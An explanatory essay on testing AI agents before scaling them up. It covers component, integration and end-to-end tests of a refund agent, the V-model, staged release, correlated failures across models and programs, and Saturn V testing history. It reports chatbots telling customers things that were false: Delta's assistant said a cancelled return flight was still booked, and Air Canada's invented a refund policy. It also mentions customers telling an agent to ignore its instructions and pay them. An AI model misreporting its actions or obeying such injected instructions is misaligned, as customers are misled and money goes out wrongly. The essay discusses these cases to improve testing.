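# Testing AI Systems Before Scaling: Component Tests, End-to-End Tests and Staged Release

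## What is tested and what scaling commits

Testing before scaling means gathering evidence about how an AI system behaves before its operator gives it more users, permissions, running copies or money. Long before AI, the builders of rockets, aircraft, railways and chemical plants had to choose which parts to test alone, when to test them together, and how much to build before the results came in. With software, a firm can withdraw a program in minutes, but it can also release a faulty one to every customer just as fast.

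A *model* is the trained network alone. An *AI system* is the model together with its instructions, tools, memory, filters, serving software and users. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, shows why the difference matters. A general-purpose model that makes things up may invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot built on it may invent a refund policy. If the chatbot can also take actions, it may pay the wrong refund or tell a customer that it has done something it has not.

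### The parts of a refund agent

Suppose an online shop wants an AI system to handle refund requests. A customer writes that her boots arrived with a split seam and asks for her money back. Five components deal with the message. A retrieval component finds the refund policy and her order and passes both to the model, which chooses the next step. The refund tool is a software function that takes an order number and an amount and issues the refund through the payment system. An output filter checks the reply before she sees it. A human approver must first agree to any refund above a limit, say $100. The *harness* is the software that runs the model on the task and manages its tools and context. The agent's *trajectory* is the full sequence of steps from her complaint to the closed case.

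OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes much the same components. It adds checks on incoming messages to catch customers who tell the agent to ignore its instructions and send them $1,000. It also advises developers to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it can change anything, whether the change is reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake.

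A *component test* tries one part with the others absent, simulated or held fixed. The shop can call the refund tool with an order it has already refunded and check what the ledger records. It can run two hundred questions through the retrieval component and count how often it returns the right document. It can give the model a fixed policy and a fixed complaint and compare the decision with the correct one. The approver is also a component, and the shop can give her a stack of cases with planted errors. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) puts tests of retrieval and guardrails at this level and observes that developers can run them on every code change, like ordinary software tests.

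An *interface* is the point where one component passes data, control or responsibility to another. An *integration test* runs two or more real components together, but not the whole system, and finds faults at their interfaces. For example, suppose the model writes amounts in dollars and the refund tool reads them in cents. Both pass their own tests, but when the model correctly decides to refund 49 dollars, the tool pays out 49 cents.

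Integration tests of agents are hard to repeat because the model may answer differently each time. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, make the tests repeatable by replacing the model with a mock that returns scripted answers. They then compare a log of the agent's steps with the steps they expected. A pass covers only the harness and the tools, because the model is not tested.

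An *end-to-end test* runs the whole system on a complete task, from first input to final effect. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is one such test for retail and airline service. A language model plays the customer, the agent has tools and a set of policy rules, and at the end a program compares the company's database with the state it should be in. This comparison matters because an agent can reply politely and confidently without having updated the database correctly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends the benchmark for this kind of work because customer service naturally exposes wrong information, policy violations, unfinished transactions and misread intentions. However, the benchmark doesn't test the whole real system, because its customers are simulated.

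The names vary between fields. Google's *Production ML systems*, a course for developers, calls a run of the entire pipeline an "integration test", and Kohl and colleagues call a test of the whole agent an "acceptance test". Both are end-to-end tests by the definition above.

Delta Air Lines' AI assistant, Concierge, can cancel flights. View from the Wing's *Delta's AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* describes a case from August 2026 in which a passenger asked Concierge to cancel her outbound flight and keep the return. Concierge replied that the return remained booked, but the refund record she posted lists both flights and a full refund of 32,400 miles and $11.20 in taxes. The blogger guesses that a round trip is one ticket with two coupons, that the request reached the ticketing system as a cancellation of the whole ticket, and that the chat reply described what the customer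 wanted instead of what had happened. This is one customer's complaint, but if that guess is right, the ticketing system may have done exactly what it was built to do, and a test that compared the reply with the ticket record would have caught the fault.

### The V-model

Systems engineers use a standard diagram, the V model, to show how tests relate to design. SEBoK's *Vee (V) Model (glossary)* (2025), an entry in an online reference work for the profession, takes its definition from a 1991 paper by Forsberg and Mooz. The left arm of the V runs down from the users' needs to the detailed design, with construction at the bottom. The right arm runs up through tests of growing scope, each opposite the level of design it checks.

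*Systems Engineering and ITS Project Development*, guidance for road-traffic technology, joins the two arms with four written plans, one for each level. Applied to the refund agent, the levels look like this:

| Level of design | What the shop writes down | Test at the same level |
|---|---|---|
| Concept of operations | Customers with a fair claim get their money back without a phone call | Validation with real customers and staff |
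| System requirements | No refund above $100 goes out without approval; every reply matches the ledger | End-to-end tests |
| High-level design | The model passes the refund tool an order number and an amount in cents | Integration tests |
| Detailed design | The refund tool rejects an order that it has already refunded | Component tests |

The top two rows differ in what the system is checked against. Engineers use "verification" for a check against the written specification and "validation" for a check against what people need. NASA's *SEH 5.0 Product Realization*, a chapter of the agency's systems engineering handbook, describes this as the difference between building the product right and building the right product. A refund agent can meet every requirement on the shop's list and still be the wrong product, for example because most customers wanted an exchange.

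The V is also useful before any test takes place. Faisandier and Adcock, in *System Validation*, recommend drafting the validation plan as soon as the first requirements exist, because writing down how to check each requirement soon shows which ones can't be checked. This would rule out "The agent should be helpful" but keep "Every reply matches the ledger." They also list waiting for the finished system before validating anything as a common mistake, so the V is not an instruction to leave the users until last. *VReAct* (2026) applies the idea inside the agent, treating its loop of planning, acting and observing as a small delivery process that needs its own checks while it runs.

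The V-model doesn't cover exposure, so a shop that has passed every test up to the third level still has to decide how many customers the agent may serve and how much money it may move.

### Four ways to grow, and what a shop can take back

*Scaling* is any increase in the users, tasks, permissions, copies or capital committed to a system. These can grow separately, and at least two of them did for Delta's assistant, Concierge. Its permissions grew when Delta let it cancel trips and offer rebooking as well as answer questions. Its user base also grew. View from the Wing reported in June 2026 that Concierge had reached 5% of app users and that Delta planned to reach 100% the following month. Falconer (2026), in *Delta rolls out AI-powered Concierge to all SkyMiles Members*, reported on 20 August that every member of the loyalty programme had it. A fault in cancellations would have mattered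 little while Concierge could only answer questions, and would have reached few people while 5% had access.

The shop can switch the refund agent off for most of its customers in minutes. Engineers call this kind of return to a smaller release or an earlier version a *rollback*. A rollback does not undo what the agent has already told people. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts how Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying a full-fare ticket. No such policy existed, and in February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars.

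Similarly, a permission is about as reversible as the actions it allows. The shop can lower the refund limit from $1,000 to $100 by changing one setting, but it has to try to recover each refund already sent individually. Reading an order leaves nothing to undo, and a draft refund that waits for human approval leaves almost nothing.

An operator can stop extra copies of an agent as long as it runs them itself. If it has given the software to other firms to run on their own machines, it depends on those firms to stop the copies. Copies of one model are also likely to misunderstand something like a refund policy in the same way on the same day, whereas human clerks would misunderstand it in different ways. Engineers call this kind of shared error a *common-cause failure*.

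Capital is the hardest to recover. A shop that has signed a three-year computing contract or dismissed its refund team cannot undo that by changing a setting. Making such commitments while tests are still running is a form of what defence planners call concurrency.

Some invented figures make the difference concrete. Let n be the number of requests the agent handles per day, p the share that it gets wrong, c the average overpayment, t the number of days before the shop notices and stops it, and r the share of the money that the shop gets back. The expected loss is then

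L = n × p × t × c × (1 − r)

Assume that the agent handles 10,000 requests a day across all customers, one in 500 results in an error, and the average overpayment is $40. If the shop takes three days to notice and recovers a quarter of the money, it loses $1,800. A canary release limits the agent to a small share of customers, and at 5% the loss is $90. If all customers have the agent and a higher refund limit raises the average overpayment to $400, the loss is $18,000. More users raise n, and wider permissions raise c. The formula excludes the unrecoverable part of the capital, which the shop loses if it abandons the project, even if no refund ever goes wrong.

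The small release has less of an advantage than it appears to, however, because the figures are based on the shop noticing the problem after three days, whatever the size of the release. If the shop notices only after twenty complaints, a release to 5% of customers will also run until it has produced twenty complaints, which will take longer.

### Three views on which tests come first

The dispute is about the order and budget of tests, and about which results should open a *gate*, a decision point where someone requires stated evidence before the next commitment. Almost nobody wants to drop any kind of test. Kohl and colleagues keep tests of the whole agent at the top of their scheme, and Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Component Testing* that unit and integration tests remain necessary.

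One side tests the parts first. NASA's handbook tells engineers to find as many errors as possible at the lowest level of integration and early in the project, when changes are least disruptive. Faisandier and Adcock add that a single check of a complete complex system could not reveal the causes of the failures it found. If the customer with the boots gets nothing, retrieval may have fetched last year's policy, the model may have misread the right one, the tool may have timed out, the filter may have blocked the reply, or the approver may have said no. The end-to-end test shows that the system failed but not which of these five causes was responsible. Testing retrieval on two hundred questions would settle the first with little effort. Kohl and colleagues, who work at BMW and Amazon Web Services, make the same case for agents. They argue that tests of the whole are slow, expensive and hard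 to automate, so a team should run many small tests and move up a level only when the lower one passes. Their evidence comes from case studies of their own framework. A good log of the trajectory also narrows the possible causes, which weakens the argument somewhat.

The other side replies that customers care whether the whole system works, which component tests do not show. Mirto and colleagues argue that agents often fail because of how the planner, memory, tools and users interact, so the evidence has to cover whole trajectories. They mapped 262 papers without appraising the quality of the studies, so their counts show what researchers have studied but not how often agents fail in this way. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) also argues that a test of a language model cannot establish how every agent built on it will behave. Faisandier and Adcock, whom the first side can also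 quote, hold that no result is definitive until the system is fully integrated and working in its real environment. Testing the whole system early can also save money. For example, it might show that most claims depend on photographs the agent cannot see, before the team wastes months of work on retrieval. NASA itself flew the Saturn V moon rocket with all its stages live on the first launch.

A third view is that the order of testing should depend on how hard each commitment would be to undo. An apology can make up for a clumsy reply, so tests of tone can wait for live customers. Money paid twice may never be recovered, so the refund tool and its interface with the model need hard testing before the agent can pay anyone. Dismissing the refund team is even harder to reverse, and calls for months of evidence from the whole system, including the weeks after Christmas. Whether to test the parts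 or the whole therefore depends on which test bears on the mistake that would be hardest to undo. Parts of this approach are already common practice. OpenAI advises developers to keep a person in charge of large refunds until they have more confidence in the agent, and to start small and add capabilities over time. Fairley, Forsberg and colleagues, in *Vee Life Cycle Model*, describe a review of progress before managers decide to start production. However, how hard a step will be to undo can be hard to judge in advance. A chatbot that only answers questions seems safe for an airline to release, but Air Canada's led to a tribunal case.

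## What tests of separate components can establish

The refund tool is the easiest part of the shop's agent to test, because it either blocks a second refund on the same order or it doesn't. The other parts give answers that vary from run to run, or that sensible people might grade differently, and each needs its own test.

### Testing each part

When the model is given the same complaint repeatedly, it can make several different acceptable decisions and occasionally a bad one. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes correctness in such systems as a property of a distribution of answers rather than of any single answer. The shop should therefore run each test case several times and record how often the decision was acceptable.

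Retrieval needs a separate score because it fails differently from the model. In *AI Assurance* (2026), Badagi, Sen and colleagues at the consultancy Thoughtworks explain that a retrieval failure leads to a fluent reply based on the wrong document, while a model failure leads to a reply that ignores or misreads the right one. A correct reply doesn't prove that retrieval worked. If last year's policy and this year's both allow thirty days for returns, the agent can answer correctly from the old one until a customer asks about something that has changed. The shop can score retrieval by whether it returned the current policy, and the model by what it decides when the tester gives it the right documents. The tester should also give the model the wrong documents, or none, and see whether it asks for help or guesses.

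To test tool selection, the tester stops the agent partway through a case and compares its next call with the calls that a competent clerk would accept. Precision is the share of the agent's calls that were warranted, and recall is the share of warranted calls that it made. An agent that refunds everyone has perfect recall on refunds but poor precision. To catch such an agent, the test set needs many cases where the agent should do nothing or pass the customer to a person.

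A filter also has two error rates, and the mix of cases in the test can make one of them seem unimportant. Suppose the output filter catches 95% of bad replies and wrongly blocks 2% of good ones. It would look excellent on a test set in which half the replies are bad. If only one in 500 live replies is bad, though, 10,000 replies contain 20 bad ones. The filter blocks 19 of them along with about 200 good ones, so more than 90% of the replies it blocks are good.

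All these scores depend on a grader, which may be a program or another language model. Let p be the share of cases that the agent really gets right, s the share of right answers that the grader passes, and f the share of wrong answers that it passes. The measured score is

p × s + (1 − p) × f

If a grader passes 95% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones, an agent that is right 90% of the time scores 87.5%, and one that is right 70% of the time scores 72.5%. The grader's errors shrink the gap between the two agents from 20 points to 15.

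Graders with clear rules make mistakes too. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems that marks a model's code by running test cases on it. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems and found that at least 59.4% had flawed test cases that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so the share in the whole benchmark is probably lower. But even if every other problem were sound, about 82 of the 500 (16%) would have a faulty grader. That is enough to distort a comparison between two models whose scores are a few points apart. Before relying on a grader, a team can check for such faults by giving it several varied correct solutions and several plausible wrong ones.

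### Stand-ins, contracts and deliberate faults

A component test needs substitutes for the other parts of the system that the component relies on. The shop can't let a test agent pay out real money, so it replaces the payment system with a test double, a stand-in that returns prepared answers. Huo and colleagues point out that a test double for an agent's tool has to copy the tool's written description as well as its behaviour, because the model's reasoning depends on that description.

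A double reproduces its author's beliefs about the component it replaces, including any mistakes. A programmer who thinks the payment system takes amounts in dollars will write a double that takes dollars, and the test will pass even if the real system takes cents. An interface contract reduces this risk by stating what each component may rely on from the other. For the refund tool, it might specify a whole number of cents, no second payment for a repeated request, and an answer or an error within five seconds. It should also specify that only the harness decides whether to retry. The shop then runs the same tests against both the double and the payment company's real test service. If the results differ, every earlier result that relied on the double is in doubt.

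Contracts are weaker where the interface is ordinary language. Mirto and colleagues observe that such interfaces act as contracts without a formal specification and can change silently. Suppose the warehouse starts to mark lost orders as "closed", a label it previously used only for delivered ones. The field still holds the same kind of text, so every contract test passes, but the model may now refuse refunds to people whose boots never arrived.

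Fault injection means deliberately making a neighbouring component fail. The test double can time out, return yesterday's order record or send a response with a missing field. The most useful fault for the shop may be a refund that goes through but whose confirmation gets lost. If the agent assumes the refund failed, it will pay the customer again. Huo and colleagues report that only 7–8% of the tests in open-source agent projects cover security, performance, resilience and similar requirements, and that most of those concern security. They add that agent frameworks rarely let developers inject faults.

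When an end-to-end test case fails, swapping one component can show where the problem is. The tester replays the case with everything else fixed, including the harness, which can change a score by itself. If the agent decides correctly once the tester supplies the right policy by hand, retrieval is the most likely cause of the failure. The same method works within a trajectory. For example, the tester can correct the agent's fourth step and let it continue. Each version needs several runs, because a single changed result may be due to chance.

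Swaps can mislead when two components depend on each other. Suppose the agent gets 70% of cases right, 80% with better retrieval, 75% with a better model and 95% with both. The separate gains of 10 and 5 points total 15, but the joint gain is 25, because the better model can use documents that the old one could not. A team that tried only one swap at a time would underestimate the value of both.

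### When the rates multiply

Suppose that a task has n steps, that every step must succeed, and that failures are independent, so that a failure at one step makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that the whole task succeeds is then the product of the separate rates:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

An agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time will complete a twenty-step task about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), if failures are independent. Huo and colleagues note that coding agents often take more than 40 steps to resolve an issue in a software project. At the same success rate per step, an agent would complete 40 steps about 67% of the time. To complete twenty steps 99% of the time, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.95% of the time, which is one failure in 2,000.

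If failures at different steps are not independent, the component rates give only a range for the overall success rate. It cannot exceed the success rate of the weakest step or fall below 100% minus the sum of all the failure rates. For twenty steps at 99%, the range runs from 80% to 99%. The top applies if all the steps fail on the same 1% of cases, and the bottom if no two steps ever fail on the same case. The 82% figure, which assumes independence, is therefore close to the worst possible result. Shared failures would raise the overall success rate, because a case that fails at five steps still counts as only one failed case.

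Multiplying the steps' success rates can also give the exact probability that every step succeeds when the steps are not independent, if each rate after the first is the rate *given that the earlier steps succeeded*. A component test can measure this rate if its inputs resemble what the component receives after the earlier steps succeed. In practice, testers often write tidy inputs by hand, and the product then applies to a system that receives tidy inputs. The product can also underestimate the whole system's success rate, because some agents notice and correct mistakes, so not every step has to succeed.

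For safeguards, by contrast, shared failures raise the combined failure rate. Suppose the output filter and the human approver each miss 5% of wrong refunds, and the money goes out only if both miss. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.25% of wrong refunds (5% of 5%). Without assuming independence, the two tests establish only that the joint miss rate is between 0% and 5%. Out of 10,000 wrong refunds, the pair could let through anywhere from none to 500, compared with about 25 if the misses are independent.

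The difficulty of the cases alone can push the figure up. Assume that nine wrong refunds in ten are obvious and neither safeguard ever misses them. The tenth is a clever forgery, and each safeguard misses half of those. Each still has an overall miss rate of 5%. But even if the approver never sees what the filter decided, both miss a quarter of the forgeries, which is 2.5% of all wrong refunds and ten times the figure for independent safeguards. In general, if θ is the chance that a safeguard misses a particular case, two equally good safeguards that judge each case separately jointly miss

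(mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The second term disappears only if all cases are equally hard. To find the joint rate, the shop has to run the filter and the approver on the same wrong refunds and count how many get past both.

### Programs that fail together

Engineers have long used spare devices to protect against hardware faults, but a spare with the same design doesn't protect against design faults. The Ariane 5 rocket's two identical inertial units, for example, both failed from the same design fault. N-version programming tries to avoid this problem in software by having several teams write the same program separately. All the versions run, and a voter takes the majority answer, which should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

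Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities write the same program without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random acceptance tests. They then ran all 27 versions on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

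The 27 programs were individually reliable. Over a million test cases, six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656, which is under 1%. Knight and Leveson used each program's failure rate to calculate the chance that two or more would fail on the same case if failures were independent, by subtracting the chances of no failure and of exactly one failure from 1. Over a million cases, this gives about 126 joint failures, a figure that follows from the test statistic they report (z = 100.51). They counted 1,255, about ten times as many. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

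Roughly half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and all the common faults that Knight and Leveson had examined occurred at both universities. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student tested for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson thought that the specification was clear and that some parts of the problem were simply harder than others.

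Knight and Leveson had tested only one problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and warned that their result might not extend to other problems. Supporters of N-version programming objected, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing the work inaccurately. The original paper claims only that voting may improve reliability less than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it never works.

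The assumption that failures are independent matters most for extremely reliable software, but Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify it there. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs, independence predicts one joint failure in ten billion runs, so a team would need tens of billions of runs to check it.

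Two programs can still help detect errors. Knight and Leveson describe railway software around Gothenburg that turned the signals red whenever two programs disagreed. A shop could do something similar by sending a case to a person whenever two models reach different decisions. This catches an error that only one model makes, but misses an error that both make, because the models then agree.

### Language models that fail together

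*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment by giving the original specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and went on to a million random cases. On 429 of those cases, at least two programs failed, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Even when the two programs in a pair came from different agents, 87 of the 158 pairs in which both failed at least once failed on exactly the same cases. The most common mistake was to draw a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

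Ron and colleagues nevertheless conclude that voting is useful, because the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of that reduction comes from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, so choosing a good program was at least as valuable as combining several.

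Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured the benefit on a wider range of tasks. They tested twelve models, five programming languages and three styles of prompt on 224 problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs in a vote came from the same model, the share was below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the language or the prompt, so a team that wants a second program as a check should use a different model rather than reword the prompt.

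Outside programming, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. In a third, 20 models rated 1,800 résumé-job pairings, and their deviations from human ratings were also correlated. Models from the same company tended to agree more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

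These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't give the joint miss rate of two safeguards. Two excellent models might give the same wrong answer to nearly every question they both miss, but both miss very few. Some of the agreement may also come from the questions, if one wrong option is much more tempting than the others. But the reason for the agreement makes little difference to anyone relying on a second model to catch the first model's errors.

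*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure more relevant to a safeguard. Among pairs of answers in which at least one model is wrong, it measures the share in which both models give the same wrong answer. Across four pairs of models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, this share ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%. Some pairs of models may therefore combine well and others poorly, so the shop has to measure the pair it plans to use.

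Adding more models does not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote because the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A shop would need an answer key to know which model was best, so a small set of cases marked by people may be more useful to it than fourteen extra models.

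Shared errors also affect grading when the grader is a language model. Kim and colleagues used some models to judge others, with the judge's own answers as the answer key. The judges scored weaker models too high because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they had made the same mistake. The inflation was often larger for models from the judge's own company. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against known correct answers. For the refund agent, people should therefore mark a sample of the cases the grader passed as well as those it failed.

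### Five mismatches between classical testing and agents

Correlated failure is one reason a system may perform poorly even when its components test well. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto and colleagues list five ways agents depart from the assumptions of classical software testing. The last column applies them to the refund agent.

| Mismatch | Classical assumption | What agents do | Example |
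|---|---|---|---|
| Determinacy | The same test gives the same result | They take different paths from the same starting point | Two customers with the same split seam get different decisions |
| Decomposition | Tests of the parts and of a limited set of interactions support claims about the system | They often fail in the way that planner, memory, tools and users work together | The customer corrects her order number, but the agent refunds the first one |
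| Specification | Engineers can state requirements as exact properties | They pursue goals such as "escalate appropriately", which depend on context | Nobody can list every complaint that needs a person |
| Environment | Stable test data and doubles can represent working conditions | They depend on services, data and people that keep changing | The payment company rewords an error message |
| Temporal | Testing before release establishes correctness | They drift as memory, software and workflows change | An exception from December influences decisions in March |

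The mismatches are Mirto and colleagues' own synthesis. They separate their findings by the kind of evidence behind them, and only the counts and distributions over their 262 papers come directly from the literature they reviewed. Of those papers, 105 deal mainly with how agents behave on tasks, 61 with safety, 47 with several agents working together, 35 with regulation and 14 with whether evidence stays valid over time. A single reviewer chose the papers. The examples of mismatch come from applied studies, and Mirto and colleagues acknowledge that evidence from the trajectories of deployed agents is scarce. Simulated environments were used in 175 of the 262 papers and real ones in only 54, so much of the research on whole trajectories also relies on stand-ins for real environments.

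Not all the mismatches are new. Mirto and colleagues acknowledge that engineers already had methods for handling changing environments and stale data, that researchers have long tested programs whose results vary from run to run, and that classical practice never assumed good components guarantee a good system. They consider the combination of three features new, or at least worse: an open-ended choice of actions, interfaces made of ordinary language, and memory that changes an agent's behaviour while it is in service.

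Under their conclusion, component tests remain valid for parts whose outputs depend stably on their inputs. The refund tool fits this description well, retrieval fits it as long as the documents stay the same, and the model fits it least. Contract tests at software interfaces and injected faults in tool responses also remain valid.

A component test result is more useful when it specifies what was tested and under what conditions. "Retrieval version 3 returned the current policy for 196 of 200 questions from July's customers" is more useful than "Retrieval is 98% accurate" because the shop can see what it tested and when the result will no longer apply. If the policy changes in August, the shop must run the test again. Passing the test does not show that the agent is ready, but failing it badly can be enough to stop a release. If retrieval finds the right policy only 70% of the time, and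 the agent cannot succeed without it, improving other components cannot raise the whole system's success rate above 70%.

Rismani and colleagues (2025) found that over 57.3% of measures for responsible AI target a single component, the model, and only 3% target the full system. They counted measures rather than the tests that companies run, and a model has many properties worth measuring. Still, *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026), which cites the count, contrasts it with aerospace certification, where auditors expect each requirement to be tested at its own level, as in the V-model.

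## Joining components one at a time or all at once

After the parts of the refund agent pass their own tests, the shop still has to connect them. In *incremental integration*, a team adds one component at a time and tests after each addition. In *all-at-once integration*, often called "big bang" integration, the team connects everything and then tests the result.

### Forty-five pairs and 1,024 combinations

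Ten components form 45 pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2), and any pair might interact badly. If each component can be an old or a new version, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, far more than most teams could test.

Joining components one at a time spreads the 45 pairs over nine rounds of testing, which makes faults easier to locate. The first join brings one new pair together, the next two, and the last nine. Suppose the shop has connected the model to retrieval and the output filter, and everything works. If replies start to quote the wrong amounts on the day it adds the refund tool, the fault probably involves that tool.

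Joining ten components one at a time takes eight more rounds of tests than joining them all at once. When the team joins the first two, it may need temporary substitutes for the other eight, which it has to write, check against the real components and then discard. The team also still has to test the whole system, a step that Boeing left out before the first flight of its Starliner capsule in 2019.

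Joining all the components at once takes only one round of testing if the system works. If it fails, any of the 45 pairs among the ten components could be at fault, but a software team can narrow them down by restoring the old versions of half the components and rerunning the test. If a single new component causes the failure, four such rounds are enough to find it, for a total of five, compared with nine for incremental joining. Halving works less well when two new components fail only in combination, because each half may then pass. An agent that fails one time in twenty needs many runs in every round. Halving also requires rerunning the system, which is impossible if the failure destroyed it, as when a rocket explodes.

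A team can also cover every pair of components without testing all 1,024 combinations of old and new versions. For ten components, six tests are enough. The first test uses only old versions. In the other five, each component uses its new version in a different set of three tests, and there are exactly ten such sets. Any two sets share at least one test, and each contains a test that the other lacks. Every pair therefore runs with both components old, with both new, and with each one new while the other is old. However, 30 of the 120 possible groups of three new components never run together, so the tests can miss a fault that needs three changes at once. Testing the complete new system requires a seventh test.

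### Mueller's order

Wernher von Braun, who directed NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, had learnt on earlier rockets to make only one major change between flights. On the Saturn I, his team flew a live first stage with ballast on top and added a live second stage only after the first had flown successfully. *Stages to Saturn* (Bilstein, 1980) describes a similar plan for the much larger Saturn V. The first launch, in March 1966, would have a live first stage and inert upper stages, and the second, in July, would add a live second stage.

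George Mueller took over NASA's Office of Manned Space Flight in September 1963. He came from the Air Force's missile programmes, where engineers had already used "all-up" testing, flying the complete vehicle from the start. On 1 November he told the three centres responsible for crewed flight by teletype that the first Saturn V was to fly with every stage live and a complete spacecraft on top, and that astronauts were to board the third launch instead of the seventh. Von Braun later remembered the original plan as even more cautious, with at least ten uncrewed flights and a first Moon landing on perhaps the seventeenth flight.

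Mueller wanted to save time and money. Building up the Saturn V in steps would have taken four flights, about a year of extra preparation and hundreds of millions of dollars, and he saw no way to reach the Moon by the end of the decade at that pace. The teletype cites earlier reviews of budget and schedule. Pressure on President Johnson to cut spending, which Bilstein also points to, may explain why NASA kept to the plan, but it can't explain why Mueller proposed it, because Johnson took office three weeks after the teletype.

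Mueller also objected to "dead-end" testing, meaning tests of equipment that could not fly on a real mission without major modification, such as a first stage carrying ballast. In Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, von Braun explains why this argument persuaded him. Water is much denser than liquid hydrogen, so a rocket with water in place of its upper stages would have been much shorter than the real one, and would have bent and met the air differently. The engineers could have filled full-size tanks with liquid hydrogen instead, but then they might as well have fired the upper stages too.

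In a simple model, each of the three stages and the spacecraft may have a design fault, any fault ends the flight, and engineers can then find and fix it. Adding these components one at a time takes four flights plus one for each fault. All-up testing takes one flight plus one for each fault, so it saves three flights however many faults there are. But every failure early in an all-up flight also destroys working upper stages and a spacecraft before anyone has learnt much about them. The first Saturn V cost an estimated $135 million and its spacecraft $45 million. The model also assumes that engineers can identify the fault after a failure, which is harder when more of the vehicle is new.

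Von Braun's staff raised objections of this kind. Walter Haeussermann asked how anyone could estimate the chance that a first stage would work on its first flight. Others worried about the second stage, which had five engines burning liquid hydrogen. Arthur Rudolph, who managed the Saturn V programme, showed Mueller models of the Saturn V and the Minuteman missile side by side and pointed out how much simpler the solid-fuel Minuteman was. Mueller replied, "So what?" Von Braun nevertheless agreed on 8 November, but asked NASA to keep a fallback plan in case problems arose before launch. Dieter Grau, another of his engineers, recalled that neither Mueller nor his opponents could guarantee they were right.

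### Ground tests before the first flight

Mueller's order applied to flights and did not cancel the tests of separate parts. Those tests were extensive because, as Bilstein notes, each Saturn component flew only once. An aircraft, by contrast, can fly for hundreds of hours before it enters service.

The five F-1 engines of the first stage show how much work this involved. Engineers began with models of the turbopump, which forces fuel and oxygen into the engine, and tested the first full-size pump in November 1960. The pump failed eleven times during development. Nine of the failures were explosions, four in tests of the pump alone and five in tests of a whole engine. The engineers redesigned the pump and ran hundreds more tests. On 16 April 1965, Marshall fired five engines together for 6.5 seconds in a test version of the first stage. Before a launch, the engines had run on the ground for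 an average of 650 seconds each, more than four times as long as they would run in flight.

The team also joined other parts before the first launch. The third stage had already flown on the smaller Saturn IB rocket, whose three flights in 1966 all succeeded. A mock-up of the Saturn V went to the launch site in May 1966 so crews could practise with it. Marshall built a simulator that ran the rocket's main subsystems together, with replica tanks that engineers could fill and pressurise.

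Even so, the complete rocket had many unexpected problems on the ground. In March 1967 a briefing agenda listed 1,200 problems, which teams planned to clear at 80 a day. A countdown rehearsal took three weeks instead of about one. Valves on the first stage opened together instead of in sequence, and crews damaged parts of the second stage by filling its oxygen tanks too fast. Rudolph said he was not surprised, since so many components had never worked together before.

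NASA tested the Saturn V's engines, then its stages, then the assembled rocket on its pad. It skipped intermediate steps only in flight, where each one would have required another giant rocket. The Saturn V therefore doesn't support skipping component tests.

### Apollo 4 and Apollo 6

The first Saturn V flew uncrewed on 9 November 1967 as Apollo 4. The first stage separated within 1.2 seconds of the predicted time, and the second shut down about 3.5 seconds late. The third stage restarted after two orbits, although some of its pressures were lower than planned. Von Braun told Rudolph that he had never thought such a flawless three-stage flight possible on the first attempt.

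Apollo 6, the second uncrewed flight, went much worse on 4 April 1968. Late in the first stage's burn, the rocket began to vibrate lengthwise about five times a second, an effect engineers call pogo. Two of the second stage's five engines then shut down early. The third stage reached a lopsided orbit but failed to restart. Von Braun said a crew would have returned safely but could not have gone to the Moon.

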